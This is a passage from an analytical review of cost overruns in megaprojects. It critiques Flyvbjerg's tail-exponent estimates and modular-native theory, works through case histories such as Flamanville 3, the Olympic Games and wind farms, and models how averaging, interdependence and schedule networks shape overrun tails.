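The threshold is a more plausible explanation. If the group fitted the later curve only to projects beyond about seven times budget, a figure near 0.92 would match the drift in the 2022 data. But the 2026 paper by Flyvbjerg and colleagues describes the tail analysis as covering all 5,596 projects with an overrun above 1. That paper uses the same database and refers to the 2025 paper for its methods.

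An α of 0.92 doesn't fit that range. If the tail starts at 1.0 times the estimate, 69 percent of the IT projects that went over budget should have cost more than 1.5 times their estimate. The real figure is about 45 percent, since according to Percival about 41 percent of IT projects went over budget and 18 percent went over by more than half. Starting the tail at 1.5 doesn't fit well either, because around eight projects should have cost more than 280 times their budget, and 280 was the maximum in the 2022 sample.

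The average cost of projects in the tail also gives a rough check on α. IT projects that cost more than 1.5 times their budget cost about 5.5 times their budget on average, which implies an α of about 1.4 if the tail follows a power law. Averages are unreliable in tails this fat, but this estimate is much closer to 1.3 than to 0.92.

The discrepancy therefore remains unexplained, and 1.3 seems the safer figure for most purposes. The choice makes little difference to a manager whose project has just doubled in cost, since the chance of another doubling is 41 percent with 1.3 and 53 percent with the other figure. It matters more to someone who funds hundreds of projects and wants to know whether an average from past projects is informative.

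### The test of modular natives

The 2026 paper uses the same database to test a theory about why tails differ. It defines a "modular native" as a building block that is modular from the start, such as a solar cell, which is repeated to form a panel, then an array, then a farm. According to the theory, projects built from such blocks should be less risky and more predictable.

The team put solar power, electricity transmission, wind power and pipelines in one group, the modular natives, and the other 19 types in another. Modular natives cost 1.12 times their estimate on average, compared with 1.54 for the rest. Their tail share was 8.3 percent versus 18.7 percent, and their α was 2.63 versus 0.97. The team reports that the differences in the tails are statistically significant. In a simple comparison of proportions, the tail shares are more than six standard errors apart, so chance is unlikely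 to explain that gap.

The four modular types have the lowest mean overruns in the paper's table, but the team classified them after noticing that the types at the top looked modular. Any four types picked from the top of a ranking will beat the rest. If someone who had never seen the results had picked these four, their top-four finish would have been impressive evidence, because there are 8,855 ways to choose four types out of 23. Flyvbjerg had described solar farms as modular in 2021, but he had already been working with the database for years.

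The team would have preferred to score every project type for modularity and correlate the scores with overruns, but nobody has an accepted way to measure modularity. It also chose not to compare modular natives with only the worst performers, such as nuclear waste storage, because leaving out the types in between would have been arbitrary. It asks other researchers to repeat the test with their own data before anyone fully accepts the theory.

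Regrouping the paper's figures shows which parts of the result depend on which projects.

| Group | Projects | Mean overrun | Tail share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular natives | 612 | 1.12 | 8.3% |
| Modular natives without pipelines | 175 | 1.08 | 5.1% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10.0% |
| All other types | 10,399 | 1.54 | 18.7% |
| All other types without IT | 5,039 | 1.33 | 19.1% |
| All other types without IT and roads | 2,953 | 1.46 | 25.6% |

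Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects and about 42 of the 51 in the tail, so the α of 2.63 mostly reflects pipelines. The nine tail projects from solar, wind and transmission are too few to learn much about how their tails fall off.

Roads perform almost exactly like pipelines, but the team classed them as "other". Moving them to the modular group would widen the gap between the groups, so leaving them out did not strengthen the team's result. Roads are still a problem for the theory, because the paper describes them as combining modular and bespoke elements. If a partly bespoke type can do as well as pipelines, something besides modularity must be able to keep overruns small. Perhaps it is experience, since most countries have built many roads.

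Removing IT from the "other" group halves the gap in means but barely changes the gap in tail shares. The group's α of 0.97 is more sensitive to IT, which makes up over half of the group and about half of its tail, because the fattest-tailed power law in a mix dominates the most extreme values. In the 2025 comparison, every type except IT has an α above 1. So the contrast between a finite and an infinite mean, which the paper presents as a difference between modular natives and everything else, seems to be mainly a difference between IT and everything else.

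An α of 0.97 probably overstates the risk of extreme overruns for a nuclear plant. The nuclear record used for the Swiss waste repository forecast implies an α of about 2.5 for overruns between 3.0 and 5.3 times the estimate. Among projects already far over budget, the odds of a much larger overrun therefore appear to fall faster for nuclear projects than for IT projects.

### The dispute over data and causes

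In 2018, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked Flyvbjerg's work over its choice of baseline, called some of its findings "fake news" and accused his group of "cherry-picking data". Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote them at length in a reply that is about as heated.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui said that the original sample of 258 transport projects was unrepresentative, relied too much on other people's studies, and should have contained 383 projects. Flyvbjerg's group answered that it had included every project with valid and reliable data, and that its first paper had already said the sample was probably unrepresentative. The group expected the bias to make overruns look smaller than they are. It also argued that the required sample size hardly depends on population size, and that its results were statistically significant anyway.

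The group is right about population size, but statistical significance only rules out bad luck in the draw, not bias from leaving out certain kinds of project. The group also cites its later datasets of 806 and 2,062 projects as replications, but they aren't independent because they include the original set. Outsiders can't easily check the data because many sources require non-disclosure agreements.

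The critics also cited studies that found smaller overruns or used larger samples. Five of them covered highway projects in US states, with average costs of roughly $1 million to $5 million, while the projects in Flyvbjerg's original set averaged $349 million. All five measured overruns from the contract, and two deliberately selected projects that had overrun. These five studies are a poor guide to overruns on large projects when measured from the decision to build.

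Another study, from an Australian think tank called the Grattan Institute, reported that most transport projects finished close to their announced costs. It removed 56 of the 542 projects in its main dataset as outliers because their overruns were higher than any in a smaller set it had collected by hand. Those 56 projects are the tail, so removing them makes the study unusable for measuring how fat the tail is. Flyvbjerg's group clearly has the stronger argument on this point.

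The disagreement about causes is harder to settle. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame scope changes and project complexity. Flyvbjerg's group accepts that these raise costs but says the root cause is human bias, which leads planners to keep underestimating both. Some planners are too optimistic, and others lower their figures on purpose to get a project approved. One planner told the researcher Martin Wachs that he had repeatedly cut cost estimates to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant.

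The group argues that honest mistakes should go both ways, whereas 86 percent of its transport projects went over budget. But costs have a long upper tail, so an honest planner who gives the single most likely cost will be too low more than half the time. This skew alone can't explain the 86 percent. If overruns were lognormal and honest estimates of the most likely cost produced the group's average overrun of 28 percent, about 66 percent of projects would go over budget. Bias could account for the remaining 20 points, and so could governments' tendency to pick the projects that look cheapest.

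Bias is a weaker explanation for fat tails. Suppose every planner underestimates by the same factor c, so that each overrun ratio is c times what an unbiased estimate would have given. The chance of exceeding x becomes (x/(cm))^−α. The threshold rises from m to cm, so more projects exceed any given overrun, but α stays the same. Bias would lower α only if it varied enormously between projects, with a few planners underestimating by a factor of ten or more.

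The IT data fit this distinction. The median IT project in the 2022 study finished on budget, so the typical estimate was not too low, yet IT has the fattest tail of any project type. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and their co-authors explained that tail by the interdependence of a system's components, which lets trouble in one part spread to others. Their explanation is much closer to the complexity that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had blamed than to bias.

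## Case histories of nuclear plants, Olympic Games, and solar and wind farms

Project databases show that nuclear plants overrun more than solar farms on average, but nuclear plants are also bigger, slower to build, harder to test and more heavily regulated, and an average can't show which of these differences matters. Case histories show what raised the cost of a particular project. They are poor evidence of how often each cause matters, because writers tend to pick cases that illustrate a theory they already hold.

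### Flamanville 3

Flamanville 3, on the coast of Normandy, is France's first EPR, a large reactor design with extra protection against meltdowns, earthquakes and plane crashes. EDF's board approved it in 2004. Builders poured the first concrete in December 2007, and EDF planned to start operating it 54 months later. It reached the grid on December 21, 2024.

The table shows the expected construction cost over those years. The estimates and target dates come from *La filière EPR* (2025), a report by France's public auditors, the Cour des comptes. The report lists the first estimate, €3.2 to €3.3 billion, as being in 2015 prices, but EDF calculated it in 2005 prices, so the table converts it to 2015 prices.

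| Date | Estimate (€ billion, 2015 prices) | Target | Main reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | 3.8 | Grid, mid-2012 | |
| December 2008 | 4.3 | Grid, end of 2012 | Civil engineering |
| July 2010 | 5.4 | Grid, 2014 | Civil engineering |
| July 2011 | 6.5 | Grid, 2016 | A halt in the work, and safety tests after Fukushima |
| December 2012 | 8.7 | Grid, 2016 | Faulty welds on a crane, trouble with valves |
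| September 2015 | 10.5 | Fuel, end of 2018 | Flaws in the lid of the reactor vessel |
| July 2018 | 10.9 | Fuel, end of 2019 | Weld repairs |
| October 2019 | 12.4 | Fuel, end of 2022 | Repairs to less accessible welds |
| January 2022 | 12.7 | Fuel, spring 2023 | Slow progress during the pandemic |
| December 2022 | 13.2 | Fuel, early 2024 | Heat treatment of the repaired welds |

The last cost estimate is 3.5 times the first. The reactor took 17 years to go from first concrete to grid connection, about 3.8 times as long as planned. The auditors put the total at €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, including interest and other costs.

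The early increases happened mainly because EDF started building before it had finished the design. When it signed the main contracts, engineers had completed only 10 to 40 percent of the necessary studies. EDF had estimated the work by scaling up from its previous reactor model, but the EPR needed 1.8 times as much concrete and 3.5 times as much steel. Engineers made about 4,500 changes during construction, and their hours rose from a planned 5 million to 22 million. Civil works that should have taken 20 months took 70.

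The later increases have more to do with how a reactor's parts depend on each other. EDF had decided to make certain steam pipes to such a high standard that it could treat a rupture as practically impossible and wouldn't have to study the consequences of one. But the 2008 contract with the welders didn't specify that standard. In October 2013, a subcontractor found that a test weld wasn't tough enough. In 2015, EDF and its supplier Framatome established that welds already on the site also fell short. They stopped work for about three months, then resumed without fixing the welds.

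The nuclear safety regulator learned of the problem only in 2017, and in June 2019 it ordered EDF to repair the welds. Eight were in the passages through the reactor building's double wall, so EDF planned to send remote-controlled robots through the pipes. It expected to spend €0.5 billion on the repair and €0.9 billion on the resulting delay.

In January 2022, EDF reported in its *Update on the Flamanville EPR* (2022) that the most complex wall repairs were complete. According to a later 2022 update of the same title, the project was delayed again in December, mainly because EDF needed extra studies on how to heat-treat repaired welds close to sensitive equipment.

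EDF also had reasons to promise too short a schedule. Its planned construction time of 54 months was less than the average for the French reactors already running, and the worldwide median in the late 1990s was 121 months. The company probably wanted to match the schedule its rival Areva had promised for an EPR in Finland, and to convince the government that it could start building a series of reactors by 2015.

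This allows a rough split of the delay. If EDF had planned for the median of 121 months, the reactor would still have taken 1.7 times as long as planned. EDF planned for 54 months, so the other factor is 121 divided by 54, or 2.2. Optimism therefore seems to account for more of Flamanville's schedule overrun than trouble on the site does, though the median is somewhat high because several long-stalled plants were finishing at the time. Flamanville had both a badly biased estimate and a badly tangled design, and their effects multiplied.

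### Do later reactors get cheaper?

In many industries, the cost of a unit falls as producers gain experience. A common way to write this learning curve is

C(n) = C(1) × n^−b

where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit. Each doubling of output multiplies the unit cost by 2^−b. If b is 0.32, for example, costs fall by about 20 percent with each doubling.

For nuclear power, b has often been negative. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Four Ways to Scale Up*, cites studies that found rising costs in the United States, Canada, France, West Germany and India, and calls this "negative learning". He attributes much of the increase to safety rules, which became stricter after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If so, later reactors were more expensive partly because they were different products from the earlier ones.

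Rising unit costs cause overruns when a planner extrapolates from the last plant, as EDF did at Flamanville. A planner who expects the rise can budget for it. Falling unit costs have the opposite effect and can keep even a mediocre builder within budget.

The main exception in Flyvbjerg's survey is South Korea, which built many of its reactors in a steady series to a standard design. The evidence is about what each reactor cost, so it suggests that repetition can make reactors cheaper but doesn't show that it makes their budgets reliable.

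EDF built the 58 reactors of France's older fleet in a few standard sizes, and connected eight of them to the grid in 1981 alone. The first reactor of each series took longer to build than the later ones did on average. So repetition helped builders work faster within a series, even though costs rose across the fleet.

Several sites have used the same basic EPR design, which makes their overruns easier to compare. The reactor in Finland had already reached 2.8 times its budget when Flyvbjerg wrote. Flamanville's cost is 3.5 times its budget, and Hinkley Point C's is forecast to be 1.9 times. The two EPRs at Taishan in China started later than the Finnish and French ones but finished first, five years late and at 1.6 times their budget.

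Hinkley Point's smaller overrun partly reflects a more realistic budget. EDF budgeted about £9 billion per reactor there, roughly three times Flamanville's original figure. The reactors are not cheaper, so the smaller overrun is weak evidence of a learning curve.

Repeating a design can also spread a fault. Taishan's first reactor had trouble with its fuel and shut down for a year from July 2021. The French auditors suspect a design flaw at the bottom of the reactor vessel that would also affect other EPRs. Engineers at Flamanville could at least study Taishan's problems before starting up their reactor.

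EDF is planning six reactors of a simplified type, the EPR2, in three pairs. In 2022 the French government put their construction cost at €51.7 billion in 2020 prices. EDF's estimate had risen to €67.4 billion by late 2023, and in December 2025 EDF put it at €72.8 billion, 41 percent above the 2022 figure. EDF has not yet built any of the reactors, and the first is due in 2038.

The auditors' breakdown of the first increase is revealing:

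| Part of the program | 2022 estimate (€ billion, 2020 prices) | Late 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| First pair (Penly) | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| Second pair (Gravelines) | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| Third pair (Bugey) | 15.3 | 16.9 |

About three quarters of the increase came from development and the first pair. The expected saving between the first pair and the second grew from 7 percent to 23 percent. One-time costs at the first site may explain some of that saving, but the larger figure also means that the budget for the later pairs now depends much more on learning that nobody has seen yet.

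### Reactors from a factory

If construction sites are the problem, one solution is to make more of the reactor in a factory. Westinghouse tried this with the AP1000, a simpler design with large sections that workers would only need to assemble on site. American utilities ordered four, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina.

Construction at both sites began in March 2013, and by June the builders at Vogtle had announced a 14-month delay. A year later, the first Summer reactor was a year late and $1.2 billion over budget, mainly because of delays in making the factory parts. At Vogtle, contractors put in 1,200 tons of steel bars that didn't match the approved design, and getting the license changed took seven and a half months. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Summer's owner then abandoned both of its half-built reactors, while Vogtle's owners finished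 theirs years late.

Flyvbjerg points out that American companies had built hardly any reactors for decades and lacked both expertise and equipment. Moving a difficult weld indoors probably helps, but the factory workers were as new to making reactor sections as the crews on site.

Small modular reactors extend this idea with units small enough for factories to produce in large numbers. In one of the leading American projects, a group of Utah utilities planned to build six NuScale reactors in Idaho. The estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, partly because of inflation, and the partners cancelled the project in November 2023, before building the first unit. In Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, Flyvbjerg expects delays and overruns on at least the first small reactors. This fits his theory, because the first unit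 of a modular design is still a first-of-a-kind project.

### The Olympic Games

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the size of Olympic overruns to six of the unusual conditions that a host accepts. These conditions reinforce each other.

A city wins the Games at least seven years in advance, and the opening date is fixed. Unlike a power company, which can open a plant late, an Olympic host that falls behind has to hire more people or pay suppliers extra to catch up. It can't save much by cutting the scope, because sports federations set the standards for the venues. It also can't easily withdraw. Denver, in 1972, is the only host to have given up the Games after winning them.

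The host also promises in advance to cover any overrun. The International Olympic Committee sets the requirements and earns revenue from the Games but doesn't share the extra cost, so it has little reason to economize. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this the "Blank Check Syndrome".

Planning an Olympic Games takes seven to eleven years, long enough for a boom to turn into a recession, for steel prices to jump, or for a terrorist attack to raise the cost of security. The Games also keep moving, so the organizers have usually never run one before. Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Games in 1932, but that experience was of little use by 1980, when its Games went 324 percent over budget.

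Normal budgeting worked poorly for the 2012 London Games. The bid included a reserve of 4.3 percent, but the real overrun was 76 percent. Two years after winning the bid, the organizers had roughly doubled the budget. When the final cost came in slightly below the new figure, they announced that the Games were under budget.

These six conditions help explain why Olympic Games go over budget, but they are less helpful in explaining why some Games overran much more than others. Montreal overran by 720 percent in 1976 and took 30 years to pay off the debt, while Vancouver overran by only 13 percent in 2010. Beijing reported a 2 percent overrun in 2008, though Chinese figures may be less reliable. All three hosts had a fixed opening date, an obligation to cover any overrun, and many years between the bid and the Games.

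The paper also doesn't compare the Olympics with similar events that lack one of the six conditions, so it can't show how much each condition contributes. The closest thing to an experiment was the postponement of the Tokyo Games from 2020 to 2021. The extra year cost billions of dollars, but the pandemic that caused the delay also added costs of its own, so Tokyo provides little evidence about how a flexible deadline would affect an ordinary Games.

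### Solar and wind farms

Crews build a solar farm by setting up rows of frames, attaching factory-made panels and wiring the panels together in groups. Each group feeds an inverter, which converts its current into the form the grid uses. The crews repeat these steps row by row. Early wind turbines were built on site, but manufacturers soon moved the work indoors. Flyvbjerg suggests that the location of a wind or solar farm is better described as an assembly site than a construction site.

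The London Array is an offshore wind farm with 175 turbines in the Thames Estuary. Construction started in March 2011. The first turbines produced electricity in October 2012, and all of them were working by April 2013. For the last six months, the owners could check the whole chain from turbine to grid while crews were still finishing the farm. By 2018, according to Flyvbjerg, builders had put up a slightly more powerful offshore farm, the Walney extension, in less than a year.

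Each turbine at the London Array supplies about 0.6 percent of the farm's capacity. If one breaks, the farm loses that share of its output while the other 174 keep running. A reactor that is 95 percent complete produces no electricity, so a few bad welds can delay the return on the entire investment.

Small units protect a project from faults that strike one unit at a time, but much less from faults the units have in common. Turbines in a wind farm share cables and substations, and a mistake in a turbine's design appears in every copy.

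Two of Flyvbjerg's other cases show how much it matters whether a team can try again. In 2014, Planet Labs lost 26 small satellites when a rocket exploded. The company built each satellite from standard parts in a few months, so it soon had replacements in orbit. At Monju, a Japanese prototype reactor, a 3.3-ton refueling machine fell into the reactor vessel in August 2010, and engineers needed ten months to get it out. Monju had already been shut for most of the time since a 1995 fire. The government closed it for good in 2016, after spending $12 billion.

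Projects built from identical units can still go badly if every site is different. Offshore wind farms use similar equipment to onshore ones but have larger overruns, and the seabed and the weather are likely causes. Google had a similar experience when it began laying fiber-optic cable in American cities in 2012. The cable was standard, but the crews never knew what they would find under the street, and in 2016 Google stopped digging and looked for alternatives such as wireless.

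Solar power was also lucky that panel prices fell. This probably made late farms cheaper and could explain part of solar's low average cost overrun. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because transmission lines also stayed close to budget without a comparable windfall.

### Which causes the cases can separate

Eight candidate causes come out of these histories. The table shows how they appear in the main cases.

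| Feature | Flamanville 3 | Olympic Games | Solar and wind farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated units | One reactor | A few dozen venues, mostly different | Many identical units |
| Early testing | Full test only at the end | Venues early, the whole event only once | First units run during construction |
| Ability to retry | Slow and expensive | None after the opening date | Replace the unit |
| Interdependence | High | High | Low, apart from shared cables and substations |
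| Duration | 4.5 years planned, 17 actual | 7 to 11 years | About 1 to 2 years |
| Novelty | New design, builders out of practice | Host usually new to the task | Familiar equipment, new site |
| Clarity of the goal | Clear output, disputed safety standard | Very clear | Very clear |
| Incentive to understate cost | Strong | Strong | Probably weaker, as developers often pay for overruns |

The features mostly occur together, so comparing a reactor with a solar farm can't isolate the effect of any one feature. Some narrower comparisons are more useful.

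Repetition seems to matter more than factory production. Vogtle and Summer had factory-made parts but little repetition, and went badly. In the 1990s Flyvbjerg helped plan a program to build 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal. Villagers built the schools on site, repeating three standard designs, and the program finished years ahead of schedule. But a village school is far simpler than a reactor, and Flyvbjerg is describing his own project, though he also cites favorable outside evaluations.

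Practice matters even when interdependence stays the same. Every EPR has the same tightly linked systems, yet Taishan's overrun was far smaller than Flamanville's. China was building many reactors at the time, whereas France had gone 16 years without starting one. Differences in wages, regulation and openness about costs could also explain some of the gap. Taishan still overran by 60 percent, so practice alone apparently doesn't bring a reactor's overrun down to that of a solar farm.

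A clear goal does little to prevent overruns. The Olympic Games have clear requirements and a fixed date, yet their overruns are among the largest on record. None of the cases combines repeated units with a vague goal, so we can't tell from them whether modular projects would keep their good record if people disagreed about what counted as finished. Flamanville gives some reason to doubt it, since much of the trouble with its welds came from a standard that the contract didn't spell out.

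Incentives and novelty are hard to separate. A sponsor who wants to understate the cost can do so more easily with a new kind of project, because there is no record of similar projects to check the estimate against. Duration is also hard to separate from the other factors, since novelty and interdependence both make projects longer.

Repeated units, early testing and the ability to retry are the hardest features to separate. They tend to occur together because a builder with many small units can test the first one early and replace it cheaply. Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022), in *How to Solve Big Problems*, see this as an advantage, arguing that step-by-step projects let people correct course or stop before they have spent too much money. They compared 203 space missions and found that SpaceX, which reuses a common design, was ten times cheaper than NASA and twice as fast, with almost no cost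 overruns. But the comparison can't separate the effects of the three features, because all of them differ between SpaceX and NASA, as do the organization and the kind of mission.

IT has the fattest tail in the Oxford data, even though programmers can usually change and rerun their code at little cost without building identical units. This suggests that low-cost retries are not enough by themselves to prevent extreme overruns. But many large IT projects don't really get to retry, since a records system for a whole country gets its real test only when hospitals start to depend on it. Ansar and Flyvbjerg describe a British program to computerize the National Health Service. The program's budget grew from £2.3 billion to £12.4 billion before the government dismantled the program in 2011.

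## Models of why repetition thins tails and interdependence fattens them

In a mathematical model, a researcher can change one feature of a project, leave the rest alone and see what happens to the tail. Case histories can't isolate the effects of features that mostly occur together, such as repeated units and low interdependence. Models can show whether an explanation could work, but most of those below have had little testing against real projects, so they are weaker evidence that the explanation is correct.

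### Averaging over many units

Suppose a wind farm has n turbines. Each has an expected cost of 1, and its actual cost has a standard deviation of s. If the turbines' costs are independent, their variances add up, so the farm's total cost has a variance of ns² and a standard deviation of s√n. The expected total is n. As a share of that total, the spread is

s√n / n = s/√n

If each of 100 turbines has a cost spread of 100 percent, the spread for the whole farm is only 10 percent. Some turbines cost more than expected and others less, so the errors mostly cancel.

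They cancel much less if the turbines tend to go wrong together. If every pair of turbines has a correlation of ρ, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρs² to the variance of the total. The variance becomes ns² + n(n − 1)ρs², and dividing its square root by n gives a relative spread of

s√[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

For 100 turbines with a correlation of 0.2, this is √0.208, or about 46 percent. Even 10,000 turbines would only bring it down to 45 percent, because the error they share never cancels. Averaging over 100 turbines with this correlation reduces the error about as much as averaging over five independent ones.

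Flyvbjerg and colleagues define modularity similarly, following Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who describe a module as a unit whose parts are strongly connected to each other but only weakly to the parts of other units. A modular design should then keep most of the variance inside the modules, which means ρ is small. Making more copies raises n but does not lower ρ.

These formulas leave out the advantage of testing the first units early, which reveals much of the shared error. Suppose costs roughly follow a bell curve and the builder updates the forecast after finishing 10 of the 100 turbines. With a correlation of 0.2, the spread of the forecast for the other 90 falls from 46 percent to about 26 percent.

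### Averaging units with fat tails

The s/√n rule requires a finite variance, and power-law units have one only if their tail exponent α is above 2. Risk software for construction usually avoids this problem by using triangular distributions, which always have finite variance. Planners enter an optimistic, an expected and a pessimistic duration for each activity, and these define the triangle. Vazquez shows in *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) that the distribution of the sum of ten such durations is already very close to a bell curve.

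Fat-tailed units add up differently. If X is the cost of one unit, then for a very large total y,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > y) ≈ n · P(X > y)

The right-hand side is roughly the chance that at least one unit exceeds y by itself. A huge total almost always comes from one huge unit, because several large ones at once are much rarer. For two units with α = 1.3 and a minimum cost of 1, the chance that at least one exceeds 100 is about 0.5 percent, while the chance that both exceed 50 is about 0.004 percent.

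The average of n units exceeds x when their total exceeds nx, so

P(average > x) ≈ n · P(X > nx) = n · n^−α · P(X > x) = n^(1−α) · P(X > x)

The table applies this to three exponents from the project data. They describe whole projects, so they are only stand-ins for the exponents of individual units.

| α of each unit | Chance of an extreme average, 10 units | Chance of an extreme average, 100 units | Units needed to cut the chance tenfold |
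|---|---|---|---|
| 2.63 (modular projects) | 2.3% of one unit's | 0.05% of one unit's | about 4 |
| 1.3 (IT, main fit) | 50% of one unit's | 25% of one unit's | about 2,150 |
| 0.97 (all other types) | 107% of one unit's | 115% of one unit's | no number is enough |

Averaging also can't explain why the modular projects have an α of 2.63. The factor n^(1−α) in the formula doesn't depend on x, so averaging makes every extreme overrun rarer by the same proportion and leaves α unchanged. If a farm's units had an α of 0.97, so would the farm. The modular projects' units must therefore have had fairly thin tails to begin with, perhaps because there is a limit to how badly installing a solar panel or a length of pipe can go.

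When costs are lognormal, an extreme total also comes mostly from one large unit, and *The principle of a single big jump* extends this to Weibull distributions, another common family. The dispute over whether overruns follow a power law or a lognormal therefore matters little for this point. The answer does affect how much averaging helps, because a lognormal's far tail thins faster than a power law's as units are added.

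When α is 1 or less, the average cost of several units is more likely than the cost of a single unit to exceed any given level above the minimum. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved this in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* for independent units whose costs follow a power law with an infinite mean. If α is exactly 1 and the minimum cost is 1, a single unit has a 33 percent chance of costing more than 3, while the average of two units has a 42 percent chance. Splitting the work halves the effect of any one disaster but nearly doubles the chance of having one, and the higher chance outweighs the smaller effect. They also showed that this can't happen if the mean is finite.

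The effect of correlation can also reverse. Chen and Wang (2024) report in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that some kinds of positive dependence make extreme totals less likely when means are infinite. For example, if units always cost the same as each other, their average is no riskier than one unit, whereas the average of independent units with infinite means is riskier.

*Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends a version of the result to power laws with an upper limit, so the result doesn't depend entirely on an infinite mean. At an α of 1.3, the safer figure for IT, averaging does help, but so slowly that few projects have enough units to benefit much.

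### A simulated cascade

So far, the units' costs have simply added up. In a 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated the interdependence they blamed for IT projects' fat tail, to see whether it could produce a power law.

Each simulated project has 300 components, a number the team chose because an earlier study had counted 273 applications in the investment banking division of a European bank. Each component costs one unit, so the project costs 300 units if nothing goes wrong. Faults travel along one-way links between components. In each project, 148 components have no outgoing links, 150 have between one and five, one has 25 and one has 75.

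The simulation picks one component at random and gives it an overrun between 0.1 and 280 units, with all sizes equally likely. Every component it links to then overruns by the same amount, as does every component those link to, until there are no more linked components to reach. The simulation covered 5,000 projects, each with new links, a new starting component and a new initial overrun.

If the faulty component has no outgoing links, the project costs at most 1.9 times its budget. If the component with 75 links has the same fault, the project costs about 72 times its budget, even if the chain goes no further. The initial overruns have an upper limit, so the extreme results come from the links.

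The best-fitting power law had an α of 1.5, fairly close to the 1.3 for real IT projects, but the simulated power law only starts at 28.7 times the budget, while the one for real projects starts at twice the budget. The goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 0.07, which the team counted as a pass, though it fails the 0.1 cutoff that Clauset and colleagues recommend.

The simulation also produces far too many extreme overruns. When the team resampled its results, an average of 881 of the 5,000 projects, or 18 percent, were in the tail, which began at about 30 times the budget. The curve fitted to the real data puts only about 15 of 4,677 projects, or 0.3 percent, beyond 28.7 times the budget. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would be about 1 percent.

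This weakens the study's suggestion that intervention by managers may not achieve much. The team inferred this because they considered the real results comparable to those of a simulation in which no manager ever steps in to contain an overrun. But the real projects had so many fewer extreme overruns that managers may well have prevented some. Alternatively, the simulation may exaggerate how faults spread, because the team chose, for simplicity, to have each fault keep its full size however far it travels.

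Flyvbjerg and colleagues took the idea from models of forest fires, in which lightning strikes one cluster of trees and the fire spreads to its neighbors. They also drew on self-organized criticality, the theory that some systems drift by themselves into a state where a small event can set off an enormous chain reaction. The team set the number of links in the simulation by hand, so they tested the chain reaction but not whether a system reaches that state by itself. They also kept the number of links fixed throughout, so the results don't show how α changes as a system becomes more interconnected, which a forecaster would most like to know. The team acknowledges that it didn't test the mechanism on real projects.

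### How delays spread through a schedule

Construction provides more direct evidence. A construction schedule is a network of activities, with a link wherever one has to finish before another can start. Many activities have some slack, and a delay passes along a link only if it is longer than the slack there.

Suppose each activity has two successors on average, and each link passes on a delay with probability 0.4. One late activity then delays 0.8 others on average, those delay 0.64 more, and the chain averages 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 late activities. If the probability is 0.6, each late activity delays 1.2 others on average, and the chain can spread through much of the schedule. In general, large cascades become possible when the probability is above 1/k, where k is the average number of successors.

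Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022), in *Activity networks determine project performance*, checked this against 323 schedules from 77 construction projects with a combined budget of more than $10 billion. Each schedule had between 100 and 16,000 activities. In projects below the threshold, less than 1 percent of activities were late by more than their slack. Above it, the share rose gradually, to 15 percent in some cases, though it stayed under 1 percent in some projects.

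In this model, interdependence has two parts that a planner can measure, the number of links and the amount of slack. More links lower the threshold, and less slack raises p. The simulated IT systems were well above their threshold because they had 1.5 links per component and every link passed the fault on.

However, the team calculated both p and the share of late activities from the same delays and slack, so some relationship between them is built in. All four authors also worked for Nodes & Links, a company that sells scheduling software.

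The same paper models how schedules grow. A planner repeatedly picks an activity and replaces it with two, which run side by side with probability q and otherwise one after the other. As the schedule grows, a smaller share of its activities lies on the critical path, the chain with no slack that sets the finish date. The share also fell in real schedules, but much faster. Vazquez (2026), a book on how networks grow, reports simulations in which the share falls as n^−0.28 for n activities when q is 0.5, about the highest value in the real projects. In the real schedules it fell as n^−0.79. From 100 to 16,000 activities, the model's share falls about fourfold and the real one about 55-fold, so the model leaves out something important.

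Vazquez has also tried to predict how late whole projects will be. Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, used 118 construction schedules with at least 1,000 activities each and assumed that the worst single activity delay determines the project's delay. The result was

P(delay > z) = 1 − exp[−(z_c/z)^(1/s)]

where z_c is the typical delay and s controls the shape of the tail. Activity delays in construction are roughly lognormal, and for that case the paper sets s to 1. The tail then has an α of 1 and the average delay is infinite.

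That can't be right for lognormal delays. The longest of a fixed number of delays is never longer than their sum, and a sum of lognormal delays has a finite mean. The paper's numerical forecasts are also hard to believe. For most of the projects, the model gives a 95 percent chance of a delay longer than about ten years.

Vazquez predicts that, with typical activity durations, doubling the number of activities adds about 15 percent to the typical delay, while doubling the length of the longest activity adds about 62 percent. If that is correct, planners should worry more about their longest activity than about how many activities they have. The prediction still seems worth testing, and Vazquez had not yet compared it with recorded delays.

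### Required steps and substitutes

A project's tail also depends on whether it needs all of its parts to work or only one of several.

Suppose ten tasks run side by side, each planned to take a year, and the project ends when the last one does. The task durations follow power laws that start at one year, with an α of 2.63 for nine tasks and 1.3 for the tenth. The chance that the project takes more than ten years is roughly the sum of the ten separate chances, or about 7 percent. The one fat-tailed task contributes 5 of those 7 percentage points, and it contributes 98 percent of the risk of running beyond 100 years. Far enough into the tail, the task with the smallest α always accounts for nearly all the risk, so standardizing nine tenths of a project may barely change its extreme risk. Google's fiber project, with its standard cable and unpredictable streets, may be an example.

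The project may also need every step to succeed. If ten independent steps each have a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 35 percent.

Substitutes have the opposite effect. If several teams try independent approaches at once and the project needs only one to work, it is late only if *all* of them are late. The chances multiply:

P(all k approaches take longer than x) = x^−α₁ · x^−α₂ · … · x^−αₖ = x^−(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ)

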